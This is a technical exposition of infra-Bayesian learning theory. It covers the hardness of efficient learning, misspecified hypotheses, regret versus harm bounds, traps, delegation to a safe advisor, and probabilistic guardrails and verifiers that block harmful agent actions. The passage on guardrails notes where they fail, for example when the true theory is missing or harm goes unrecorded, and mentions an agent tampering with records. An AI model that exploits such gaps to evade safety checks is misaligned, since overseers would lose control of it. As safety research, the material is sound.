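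The learner runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is uninformative for short runs. For a problem the size of the tank's, with *S* = 1 and a reward equal to one outcome coordinate between −1 and 1, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 100 billion rounds, or about 190,000 years at one minute per round. A better choice of λ would reduce this to roughly 340 years. The learner may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

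### Small changes that make learning hard

*Planning* means finding the action with the best guarantee when the true hypothesis is known. A fast learner can usually serve as a fast planner. The planner runs the learner in a simulation where nature always picks a worst distribution, then selects one of the learner's actions at random. If regret is low, most of these actions have nearly the best guarantee. So where planning is intractable, learning is too, provided a computer can quickly find nature's worst response to any action. Kosoy and Pathak use this argument for the first three results below.

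| Change to the linear problem | Planning | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Actions form a polytope, such as a box | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The outcome's coefficients depend on the action (trilinear constraints) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A special class with very many actions and hypotheses | Easy | NP-hard |

An efficient learner for any of these families would yield a fast algorithm, possibly a randomized one, for every problem in NP.

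A *simplex* is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The proof for simplex-shaped outcomes expresses a classic problem as a planning task. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point gets two outcome coordinates. The action determines the difference between the two, and the reward is the sum of all the coordinates. Nature sets the smaller coordinate of each pair to zero, so the guaranteed reward is the sum of the absolute differences. To maximize it, the planner must choose the sign of each point's difference, which amounts to assigning the point to a group. With 50 points there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations of signs.

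The second result matters for ordinary controls, such as the doses of several medicines. If each medicine has its own maximum dose, the possible actions form a box. In the proof's version of the problem, the best action is always at a corner, and a box with *n* dimensions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> corners. A ball would instead limit the doses jointly, so a high dose of one medicine would lower the maximum for the others.

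Kosoy's thesis still allowed trilinear constraints. The proof that they are hard uses equations that fix the mean outcome completely, so the difficulty does not come from worst-case reasoning. The expected reward is then a cubic function of ratios between the action's coordinates, and its maximum determines the size of the largest clique in a network.

In the fourth case, each hypothesis corresponds to a set of *k* points, and the best action is to name that set. But the learner doesn't know the hypothesis. It sees the same network on every round, and its reward is the share of pairs in its chosen set that are linked. If the network contains a clique of *k* points, these observations are consistent with the hypothesis for that clique, whose maximin value is 1, so the learner must find a clique to keep its regret low. A fast planner for every hypothesis therefore isn't enough, and Kosoy and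 Pathak leave open what other kind of help would be enough.

Learning stays easy if there are only a few actions and the learner can list them. Exp3, a standard algorithm for learning against an adversary, keeps regret low in polynomial time in this case, whatever the hypotheses are. It also works when actions are mixtures of a few basic options, because choosing among the options at random does at least as well as any fixed mixture. It becomes impractical when each action combines many separate choices, since thirty on-off switches already give about a billion actions.

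### Which structural errors the efficient class covers

In the simplex result, an outcome can be any point of the simplex, but the hardness also holds for discrete outcomes, such as the results of a medical test. Kosoy represents each result by a corner of the simplex, so the mean outcome is the list of probabilities. Where nature shows the learner the point (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the original proof, it can instead draw one of the three corners with those probabilities. The mean and the expected reward are the same, so the proof still works. Unless NP problems have fast algorithms, no efficient learner can handle every class of linear equations on the probabilities of discrete outcomes.

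The problem is easier when there are only two possible results, such as success and failure, because the simplex is then a line segment and therefore a ball. Planning is also fast when a known hypothesis has few equations. With 20 possible results and three equations, for example, linear programming expresses an action's guarantee as the highest value among at most 4,845 linear formulas, and a computer can maximize each formula separately over the ball of actions. The hardness proof, by contrast, uses as many equations as the network has points. Kosoy and Pathak do not consider whether learning is also fast when there are few equations.

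A designer could instead draw a ball around the simplex and use the efficient learner. True hypotheses would stay true, but their guarantees would weaken, because the ball also contains points with negative "probabilities". With 20 possible results and no equations, the lowest possible "probability" of a given result falls from 0 to −0.9.

Within the efficient class, a missing variable is harmless if it affects only what the equations leave open. For example, a hypothesis about the tank can omit the weather if the controller records the room temperature. If the controller records only the warming of the water, the equation becomes *g* = *a* × *u* − *k*, where *k* is 0.4 by day and 0.5 at night, and no informative hypothesis in the class is true. The earlier remedy of allowing a range of cooling rates is unavailable because a range requires inequalities and this class has only equations. Adding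 a thermometer for the room solves the problem, but only if someone realizes that the room temperature matters.

Kosoy's own examples show how narrow the class is. The traffic controller's loss multiplies the number of trips by a waiting time that depends on the action, so it isn't linear in the required sense. In the example with three symptoms, the outcomes are discrete, and the probability of symptom C given the other two depends on the doses, which makes the outcome's coefficients depend on the action. An exhaustive search might be feasible for three symptoms, which have eight combinations, but thirty symptoms have about a billion.

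Less is known about problems in which actions change a state. If each episode is treated as a single round, every plan counts as an action. With ten states, four actions and thirty steps, there are more than 10<sup>180</sup> plans, far too many for Exp3. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is efficient. Appel and Kosoy's has a better regret rate, but they give no bound on its computation. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether their techniques can produce an efficient learner for Appel and Kosoy's setting.

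## When every hypothesis is false

The narrower a hypothesis class is, the more likely it is to contain no true hypothesis. If it contains none, Appel and Kosoy's theorem guarantees nothing, even if one hypothesis is only slightly wrong. What the agent can still rely on depends on how far the environment is from the nearest hypothesis and whether the agent can tell.

### Slightly wrong hypotheses

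The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under two distributions at distance ε differ by at most ε.

Suppose that *M* is false, but that after every history and for every action the environment's distribution is within ε of some member of *M*(*a*). The designer can then widen each credal set to

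*M*<sub>ε</sub>(*a*) = { μ : the distance from μ to *M*(*a*) is at most ε }

This is still a credal set. It is convex because, if two distributions each have a neighbour in *M*(*a*) within ε, any mixture of the two is within ε of the same mixture of their neighbours. The environment is consistent with *M*<sub>ε</sub>, so the widened hypothesis is true, and its maximin value is at most ε below that of *M*. An agent that uses widened hypotheses therefore satisfies

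expected total reward ≥ *T* × (*V* − ε) − *R*

where *V* is the maximin value of *M* and *R* is the regret bound for the widened class. Appel and Kosoy's treatment of infinite classes relies on the same device.

With ε = 0.02 and 10,000 rounds, the error can cause a loss of up to 200 successes. The loss can be this large for the machine with the hidden valve. Under the hypothesis, mode B succeeds at least 60 percent of the time, but wear has lowered the rate to 58 percent when the valve is shut, and mode A then succeeds only half the time. If the valve stays shut, no agent can expect more than 5,800 successes, however much it learns, while the hypothesis implies at least 6,000.

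In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, regret over 10,000 rounds was at most 1,300, so the 200 that an error of 0.02 can add hardly matters. Over a million rounds, the regret bound was 15,000, while the same error can add 20,000. The amount added by the error becomes the larger of the two after roughly half a million rounds.

Widening can make the regret bound much worse, although this comparison assumes that the bound stays the same. Suppose one of a million numbered actions succeeds 70 percent of the time and the rest succeed half the time. Twenty further actions serve as clues, one for each binary digit of the good action's number. A clue succeeds with probability 0.51 if its digit is 1 and 0.49 if it is 0. An agent can work out the number by trying each clue about 22,500 times, or 450,000 rounds in all. After widening by 0.02, a clue that succeeds half the time is consistent with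 either digit. If every clue succeeds half the time, the agent has to search the million actions one by one, even though widening lowered the value of each hypothesis only from 0.70 to 0.68.

The designer doesn't have to know ε in advance, because the class can contain each hypothesis at eight widths, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64 and 1. This increases the number of hypotheses from 1,000 to 8,000 but raises the error limit β only from 14.5 to 16.6. If the true ε is 0.015, the version with width 0.02 is true, and the agent has low regret against it. The agent therefore loses at most about twice ε per round, plus whatever the larger class adds to the regret.

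This is compatible with *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), which concludes that knowing a model is wrong, without a limit on how wrong, amounts to having no structural knowledge. The learner in that paper has to identify which actions are nearly the best, whereas the guarantee here is only for a reward that falls as ε grows.

### The same term in ordinary bandit theory

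A loss proportional to ε*T* is familiar from ordinary bandits. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is supposed to be a linear function of *d* features of the action. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, review the case where the best linear function is within ε of the truth at every action. The standard regret bound is of order

*d*√*T* + ε√*d* × *T*

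and no algorithm can avoid a loss of order ε*T*. With 100 features and ε = 0.02, the second term is 0.2 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is ten times ε. The extra factor √*d* has a similar source to the trouble with the clues: small errors make it unreliable to infer one action's reward from the results of others. The widening bound has no such factor, but only because this cost is part of *R*.

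The term remains in recent results for new settings. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends a bound of this form to problems where a Markov chain determines the circumstances of each choice. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), a wrong model adds a fixed loss to every step. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has a term that grows linearly with the number of episodes, and it notes that in general even an oracle learner would incur it.

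*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) obtains a term proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts it to a quarter. But the term still grows linearly with *T* and cubically with the episode length. The regret is also defined by a different objective, which includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

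Liu and colleagues remove the linear term by assuming that the error is smaller at better actions. The error at each action can be at most a fraction ρ of the gap between that action's reward and the best action's. If the best action earns 0.7 and ρ is 0.1, the linear function may be off by 0.04 at an action that earns 0.3, but it has to be exact at the best action. If ρ is small enough, of order 1/√*d*, regret is again of order √*T*. The assumption helps explain why crude models often lead to good decisions, but it is hard to check because the designer would have to know which action is best.

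### Models that are accurate only in places

A bound with a single ε requires the hypothesis to be close to the truth everywhere. Appel and Kosoy object that realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. The tank's formula might work well at 60 degrees and badly at 95, where the water starts to boil off.

Suppose that in each round the controller tries to hold the water at one of these temperatures and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. The fitted hypothesis gives success a probability of 0.90 at 60 degrees and 0.95 at 95 degrees, but the actual probabilities are 0.88 and 0.40.

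| Hypothesis | Guarantee at 60 degrees | Guarantee at 95 degrees | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |
| Widened by 0.55 at both temperatures | 0.35 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Widened by 0.02 at 60 degrees, wide open at 95 | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |

An agent that trusts the fitted hypothesis chooses 95 degrees and earns 0.40. Widening the hypothesis by the same amount everywhere makes it true, but the widening must cover the large error at 95 degrees, which ruins the guarantee at 60. Allowing any outcome for the actions where the hypothesis is unreliable avoids this. The maximin value depends only on the action with the best guarantee, so a hypothesis can allow any outcome for every other action without lowering that value. Appel and Kosoy use hypotheses of this kind in their proof for robust Markov decision processes.

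Such a hypothesis is harder to test, because only the action it recommends provides evidence about it. Somebody also has to know where the formula fails. If nobody does, the hypothesis class can include versions that leave different regions open, but the agent may need many experiments to find out which are true.

Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner handles only equations, so it can't use any of this. They do prove that when an outcome misses the true equations by some distance, the reward falls short of the guarantee by at most a constant times that distance. But they use this result to deal with noise, and their regret bound still requires equations that hold exactly.

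### What the vacuous hypothesis guarantees

As ε approaches 1, the widened hypothesis turns into the vacuous one. With that hypothesis in the class, the theorem applies in every environment. If no other hypothesis is true, the guarantee is

*T* × (best worst outcome) − regret

where the best worst outcome is the highest reward that some action earns whatever happens. Every attempt with the machine might fail, so its best worst outcome is zero. The theorem then says that the agent's total reward over a million rounds is at least −15,000, which is true of any agent, since rewards are never negative. The guarantee becomes useful if some action has a reliable minimum. If the agent can rent out the machine for 0.3 per round, for example, it earns nearly 0.3 per round on average even when everything else it believes is wrong.

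Ordinary Bayesian learners don't have this protection. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, calls a way of making decisions *safe* if its long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the highest payoff the agent could guarantee. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the learner considers only two possibilities, 90 percent and 40 percent. On each round it can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. The learner settles on 40 percent, which is closer to the true probability in relative entropy, and ends up always betting on tails. It loses 0.2 per round on average, although it would lose nothing by staying out. If the hypothesis class also contains the vacuous hypothesis, an agent with low regret against every true hypothesis must do nearly as well as it would by staying out, so its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

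### Running out of hypotheses

An agent that knew its hypotheses were all false could stop relying on them. E2D provides a partial test, because it drops a hypothesis once its accumulated error exceeds β. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops a given true hypothesis. If E2D drops every hypothesis, this is a sign that all of them are false. The probability of a false alarm, in which it drops them all even though one is true, is at most δ, which was one in a thousand in the earlier example.

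The algorithm doesn't specify what to do when no hypotheses remain. The shortfall that E2D minimizes is then zero whatever the agent does, so every choice counts as a minimum. The designer has to add a rule, such as stopping or calling a person. If the class includes the vacuous hypothesis, whose credal sets contain every prediction, that hypothesis is never ruled out. The alarm is then that only the vacuous hypothesis remains, after which E2D accepts any action whose predicted reward is at least the best worst-case reward.

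The alarm can take a long time to go off. Suppose the agent takes the same action every round, the action succeeds half the time, and the market predicts this correctly, but a hypothesis claims a higher success rate. With β = 14.5, E2D drops the hypothesis after about 14.5/*D*² rounds, where *D* is the Hellinger distance between the market's prediction and the hypothesis.

| Lowest success rate the hypothesis allows | Rounds until E2D drops it | Shortfall by then |
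|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 140 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 690 | 140 |
| 0.60 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 0.55 | 11,600 | 580 |
| 0.52 | 72,500 | 1,450 |

Halving the error makes detection take about four times as long, so a smaller error causes a larger total loss before E2D detects it. An error of 0.02 goes undetected for all 10,000 rounds, for a total loss of 200. Dropping the hypothesis may also hurt the agent more than it helps. If only the vacuous hypothesis is left, the guarantee falls from 0.50 to the best worst-case outcome, whereas the widened hypothesis would still guarantee 0.50. This is another reason to include each hypothesis at several widths.

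The table assumes accurate predictions, but Appel and Kosoy prove only that the predictions approach the credal sets of true hypotheses. E2D compares each hypothesis with the market's predictions rather than directly with the outcomes. Suppose the only informative hypothesis gives an action a success rate of exactly 60 percent, and the actual rate is 90 percent. The pessimistic bettor and the bettor on a uniform distribution both lose money. No one else bets against the hypothesis, so the market keeps predicting about 60 percent and E2D doesn't detect the error.

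That error is harmless to the guarantee, because it only makes the reward higher than promised. For errors in the other direction, Appel and Kosoy's proof gives more than their theorem states. It uses the truth of *M* only to show that E2D probably keeps *M* on the list. The other ingredient is the limit α on the total amount by which the market overestimates the reward. They state this limit for environments that are consistent with some hypothesis in the class, which includes every environment once the vacuous hypothesis is in it. So if *M* is still on the list after *T* rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's expected rewards, added up over the rounds, are at least

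*T* × *V* − 2*T* × dec − α

whether or not *M* is true. Here dec is the decision-estimation coefficient from the regret bound.

With the earlier numbers, the last two terms come to about 13,000 over a million rounds. If E2D still keeps a hypothesis that predicts at least 0.6 per round after that long, the agent has almost certainly received an average of at least 0.587 per round. An error that reduced the reward by 0.02 on every round would add up to a shortfall of 20,000, so E2D would almost certainly have dropped the hypothesis by then. The fact that E2D has kept a hypothesis is therefore evidence that the agent has received roughly the predicted reward, but not that the hypothesis is true.

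In particular, it provides no evidence about actions the agent has not taken, because E2D weights the error for each action by the probability of taking it. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, mode A succeeds at most 20 percent of the time and mode B at least 60 percent. The hypothesis is right about B, but A actually succeeds 90 percent of the time. An agent with no hypothesis that gives A a higher success rate always uses B, so the error about A never counts. Economists call a stable situation of this kind a *self-confirming equilibrium*. As Lanzani defines it, the agent's action is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs match everything the action reveals.

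Here the agent only misses an opportunity. The danger is greater if the mistake concerns an action for emergencies, such as opening a drain when the tank overheats. Years of normal operation provide no evidence about the drain, so the agent can't discover the mistake before the first emergency.

### Scoring distributions instead of excluding them

A credal set either contains a distribution or excludes it. In July 2026, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a graded alternative, in which a belief is a function that scores every conceivable distribution by how inconsistent it is with what the agent believes. A credal set is the special case in which the score is zero inside the set and infinite outside. The agent combines beliefs by adding their scores. Kosoy and Pathak cite the proposal for its examples of beliefs that probabilities cannot express.

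Suppose an agent believes that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and also that it is between 0.7 and 0.9. As credal sets, these beliefs contradict each other, and the sum of their scores is infinite everywhere. If each score is instead the squared distance to the range, the sum has a minimum of 0.005 at 0.65. The agent still has a usable belief, and the minimum being above zero shows that the original beliefs conflict.

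Bayesian updating contains a similar signal. In Dalrymple's framework, adding the scores for the prior, the likelihood and the data gives the usual posterior plus a constant. This constant is the *surprisal* of the data, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner's hypotheses together assigned to the data. Ordinary updating discards the constant when it rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For the learner who saw three heads and considered biases of 50 and 80 percent, the surprisal is −ln 0.32, or about 1.1.

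A high surprisal does not prove that the hypotheses are wrong, since 100 flips of a fair coin have a surprisal of 69 even for a learner who knows that the coin is fair. To judge the hypotheses, we have to compare their surprisal with that of a rival description. Lanzani compares the best hypothesis with the best distribution in a much larger set.

Infra-Bayesian beliefs already contain some grading if each distribution has a scale, as in the program by Aryal and colleagues. However, Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds use plain credal sets.

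To act on a graded belief, an agent can use the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues with the score as the penalty. An action's value is then the lowest total of expected reward and score over all distributions. One of these distributions is the actual one, and its total cannot be less than the lowest. It follows that

actual expected reward ≥ value − score of the actual distribution

This holds in every environment, so it doesn't require a true hypothesis. If the score is the total variation distance to *M*(*a*), the value of each action equals its guarantee under *M*, and the inequality gives the loss from widening for every ε at once.

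But the agent still incurs the score as a loss on every round, so the linear loss remains. Grading also provides no evidence about untried actions. For learning, a graded hypothesis is similar to the earlier series of widths, since the distributions with scores up to ε form the set widened by ε. The series has the advantage that Appel and Kosoy's regret bound applies to it directly, while a designer of graded beliefs has to choose a score for every distribution.

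Grading helps more in choosing an action when nobody knows how wrong the hypothesis is. Suppose action A earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, while action B earns 0.7 for success and 0.5 for failure. The hypothesis gives A a 0.8 probability of success and B a 0.9 probability.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward if the hypothesis is exact | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Worst expected reward at distance 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
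| Worst expected reward at distance 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Largest distance at which the reward still reaches 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A designer who widens the hypothesis by 0.1 gets an agent that chooses A. If the actual distance is 0.3, that agent may earn only 0.50 instead of 0.62. In *robust satisficing*, the designer sets a target instead of a width. One version, in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), picks the action that still reaches the target at the largest distance. With a target of 0.6, it picks B without any estimate of the error. With a target of 0.7, it picks A, because B falls short even if the hypothesis is exact. The designer therefore still has to judge which target to set.

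Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare the two approaches for a learner that trains on one distribution and is then used on another. An ordinary learner's bound contains a constant *L* times the distance between the two distributions. Widening the set of distributions reduces the distance that enters the bound, while robust satisficing replaces *L* with a smaller number. Both improvements have a drawback that grows with the amount of caution. Widening does better when the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when the designer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size. Reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift.

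The agent can also adjust its caution as evidence comes in. Lanzani's agent uses relative entropy as the penalty and divides it by a number κ, so a higher κ means more caution. It sets

κ = misfit / (*c* × number of rounds)

where the misfit is the logarithm of how much better the best distribution in the larger set explains the data than the best hypothesis does. In the coin example, the misfit per round settles at about 0.08. If the designer's constant *c* is below 0.2, the agent becomes cautious enough to stop betting on tails and stays out. Lanzani proves that for a suitable *c* this rule is safe, and that it is nearly optimal when some hypothesis is nearly right.

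The proof doesn't cover bandit problems, where the hypotheses that best explain one action's results may make different predictions about another's. Even where the proof applies, the agent's behaviour may never settle. When its hypotheses explain an action's results well, the agent gradually becomes less cautious and switches to a riskier action. If they explain the new results badly, it becomes cautious again and switches back.

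## From regret bounds to safety bounds

An agent can have low regret and still do a lot of harm. Suppose a round earns 0 if somebody gets hurt and 1 otherwise, and a true hypothesis guarantees that some action never hurts anyone. The maximin value is then 1 per round, so the agent's regret is the expected number of rounds with an injury. Over a million rounds, a regret bound of order √*T* permits about 1,000 such rounds, ignoring constants. The earlier bound for 1,000 hypotheses, which includes the constants, permits 15,000. The total permitted keeps rising as the agent continues, although the permitted rate falls.

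With few actions, a learner can do much better than this. If one of *n* actions never does harm, a learner that abandons each action after its first injury causes at most *n* − 1 injuries, however long it runs. But this rule doesn't help when there are millions of actions. It also fails if even the safest action occasionally does harm, because the learner eventually abandons every action.

The bound permits even more if the reward also covers ordinary performance. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as 10,000 ordinary failures. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so a success earns 1, a failure 0.9999 and a catastrophe 0. An agent that fails on all of a million rounds then has a regret of only 100. A regret bound of 1,000 allows about 900 catastrophes in addition to these failures.

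Regret is also an expected value, so a one percent chance that every round goes wrong adds 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds, which is within the bound of 15,000.

An agent's total reward can stay above the guarantee long after its reward per round collapses. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees 0.6 per round, and the agent earns 0.86 per round for 10,000 rounds and then nothing for 2,000. Its total is 8,600, while the guarantee for 12,000 rounds is 7,200. The agent could earn nothing for another 2,333 rounds before its average fell below 0.6. This could happen if the agent found an action that beat the guarantee but later stopped working. Another action would still earn 0.6, but because of the early surplus, the theorem doesn't require the agent to switch to it.

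A designer can rule out such a long collapse by restarting the algorithm every 1,000 rounds. A true hypothesis holds after every history, so the theorem applies to each block separately. With the earlier settings, regret is at most about 410 per block, so the agent's expected average is at least 0.19 in every block. But restarting raises the regret bound for all 12,000 rounds from about 1,450 to almost 5,000.

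### Traps

Restarting a learning algorithm does not undo the effects of its earlier actions on the environment. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of a trap. Action *a* earns 1 and changes nothing, while action *b* moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can fall into the trap on its first move. If it starts with *a* with probability *q*, it can expect to lose a share 1 − *q* of the total reward in the first environment and *q* in the second. Its expected loss is therefore at least half the total reward in one of the two environments, regardless of what it learns after the first move.

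The maximin rule doesn't necessarily keep an agent out of traps. We can show this by adding a third action, waiting, which earns 0.3 and changes nothing, and giving the agent a single partial hypothesis that allows both environments. Always waiting guarantees 0.3 per round. Tossing a coin once to choose between *a* and *b*, and then repeating that action, guarantees an expected 0.5 if nature fixes the environment before the toss. An agent that follows the maximin rule therefore accepts a 50% chance of ruin. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to limit the probability of ruin separately.

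The regret bounds of Appel and Kosoy don't help with traps. If an agent earns 0 forever after falling into a trap, every hypothesis that guarantees more than 0 is false, because the guarantee must also hold after the agent has fallen in. Treating a whole episode as one round avoids this problem only if the world resets after each episode. It doesn't reset if, for example, a robot is damaged falling down the stairs and is still damaged when the next episode starts.

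Some researchers instead measure each episode's regret against the best policy for that episode alone, taking earlier events as given. The damage from a trap then counts against only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this kind over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. However, Aryal and colleagues have tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit problem that contains a trap.

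### Leaving the dangerous steps to an advisor

Kosoy's 2019 paper proves a regret bound for environments with traps by giving the agent an advisor. In each round the agent either acts or *delegates*, letting the advisor act while the agent watches. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best long-term action. It can otherwise be quite incompetent, and if no action is dangerous, an advisor that acts at random is good enough.

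Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent divides time into intervals and proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. On each round, it checks the action that the policy recommends. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
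3. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards any hypothesis whose probability has become too low.

This works because the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. As long as the correct hypothesis remains, the agent acts on its own only when the advisor might take the same action.

Suppose the agent discounts future rewards so that roughly the next million rounds matter. Ignoring constants, its regret bound is about 1,000,000<sup>3/4</sup> ≈ 32,000, and it delegates about 1,000,000<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 32 times. Regret is measured against the best policy for the entire future, so falling into a trap early can add almost a million to the regret. A bound of 32,000 therefore limits the probability of falling into such a trap to about 3 percent. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses *N*, as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>. Ten hypotheses multiply it by about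 32, which raises it to about a million, the largest possible regret, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The theorem assumes realizability for both the environment and the advisor, so a variable missing from the agent's model can lead to a fatal mistake. Suppose a human operator drains a tank only after checking that nobody is in the basement, and the agent's description of the state leaves out the basement. The agent sees the operator open the drain in a state that looks like the current one, concludes that opening it is safe, and floods the basement while somebody is inside. The operator's check is a confounder, like severity in the hospital's records.

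Nobody appears to have published an infra-Bayesian version of this theorem. Such a version could replace the exact description of the advisor with a partial one, such as that the advisor avoids traps given everything it can see. But the agent could safely copy the advisor's actions only if it also knew that it saw everything relevant that the advisor sees.

### Bounding harm without experiments

Another approach is to block dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a *guardrail*, a program that calculates an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action does harm and rejects the action if that limit is above some threshold. The guardrail learns from available data, so nobody has to try a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous.

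The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can go wrong because the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. If the committee instead acts only when its most worried member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk is acceptable too. The guardrail applies this rule but leaves out members whose theories have become too implausible.

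A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic description, so the true theory is an exact hypothesis. The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

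then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is correct at all times and for every action anyone proposes.

The proof uses 1/*p*, where *p* is the current probability of the true theory. If the data come from that theory, 1/*p* does not increase on average, and the probability that such a quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, *p* never falls below δ times its starting value, and this product is more than α. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory.

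Suppose 1,000 theories have equal prior probabilities and δ is 0.01. Then α has to be just below 0.00001. After some observations, three theories have almost all of the probability, and the guardrail drops the others because they are too improbable.

| Theory | Current probability | Probability that the proposed action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

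The average probability of harm, weighted by the probabilities of the theories, is about 0.003. The guardrail's upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.5, because it still keeps theory C. With a threshold of 0.05, a program that used the average would allow the action, but the guardrail blocks it. If later observations reduce C's probability below one in 100,000, the bound falls to 0.02 and the guardrail allows the action.

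Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten actions, whose average rewards depended on ten unknown parameters, each 0 or 1. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent rarely died but earned little when α was close to 0, because the guardrail blocked almost everything, and it died often when α was close to 1. Intermediate values gave results similar to using the average probability of harm. The 1,024 possible parameter settings were equally likely at first, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, which makes the guardrail very cautious.

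The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true theory to block any action with more than a 10 percent chance of an explosion. The agent still died often, because the limit applied to each action separately. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of killing it, it dies with probability 93 percent.

### When the true theory is missing

In the experiment, the guardrail's class always contained the true theory. If the class lacks the true theory, no value of α satisfies the condition and the proof fails. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations, beliefs then settle on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, as in Lanzani's coin example. But such a theory can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a machine has a gauge, and injuries are independent of its readings.

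| | Gauge reads high | Somebody gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Second theory | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The first theory underestimates the risk by a factor of ten, but it is closer to the truth overall, with a relative entropy of 0.014 per round against 0.020 for the second. If the two theories have equal prior probability, the second's posterior probability typically falls below one in 100,000 after about 1,900 rounds. A guardrail with α = 0.00001 then excludes the second theory and reports a risk of 0.001. By then about 19 people have been hurt, while the first theory predicted two. A partial hypothesis that bounds the risk at 0.02 and makes no prediction about the gauge would avoid this, as in the example of the odd-numbered bits.

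This kind of guardrail can handle some harms that no sensor records. Suppose one theory defines harm as what actually happens, and another defines it as what the recording system registers. While the recording system works, both theories predict the same data, so the evidence cannot favour either, and a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But someone has to include a theory that counts the unrecorded harm, as with the neighbour's well.

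### Theories about part of the world

Bengio and colleagues list partial theories among their open problems because a complete theory of the evidence will usually be too large to calculate with. When people consider a dangerous decision, they come up with cautious accounts of what could go wrong, and these accounts leave out most of the world. A bound that needed only such partial theories would no longer require one theory that is correct about everything.

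Burgess and Cohen are working on this in *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their models do not have to predict every observation. A weather model, for example, is *active* only when the next observation concerns the weather. Burgess has proved that if a collection of these models contains an accurate one, the combined predictions become accurate on the rounds when that model is active. Their undated poster states a second theorem, an inequality that holds with probability 1 − δ on those rounds. The poster describes the extension of the harm bound as work in progress. A third theorem, that the inequality approaches an equality, was still unproved.

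These partial models are less flexible than partial hypotheses. In infra-Bayesian terms, the credal set of such a model contains a single distribution when the model is active and every distribution when it isn't. The model can therefore leave out the machine with the hidden valve, but it can't express that mode A succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Kosoy's incomplete models from 2017 can express both, but their convergence theorem doesn't bound harm.

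A harm bound for partial models would also leave gaps, because it would apply only on rounds when an accurate model is active. The agent doesn't know which of its models are accurate. If the weather model is accurate but no model of politics is, the agent has no guarantee for an action whose risks are political.

### Checking a plan against a set of distributions

A verifier can use credal sets directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes designs with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves an upper bound on the probability, according to the model, that the system violates the specification. The model can be set-valued. Human behaviour is too complicated to predict precisely, so the paper suggests that the model specify a set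 of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check every one of them.

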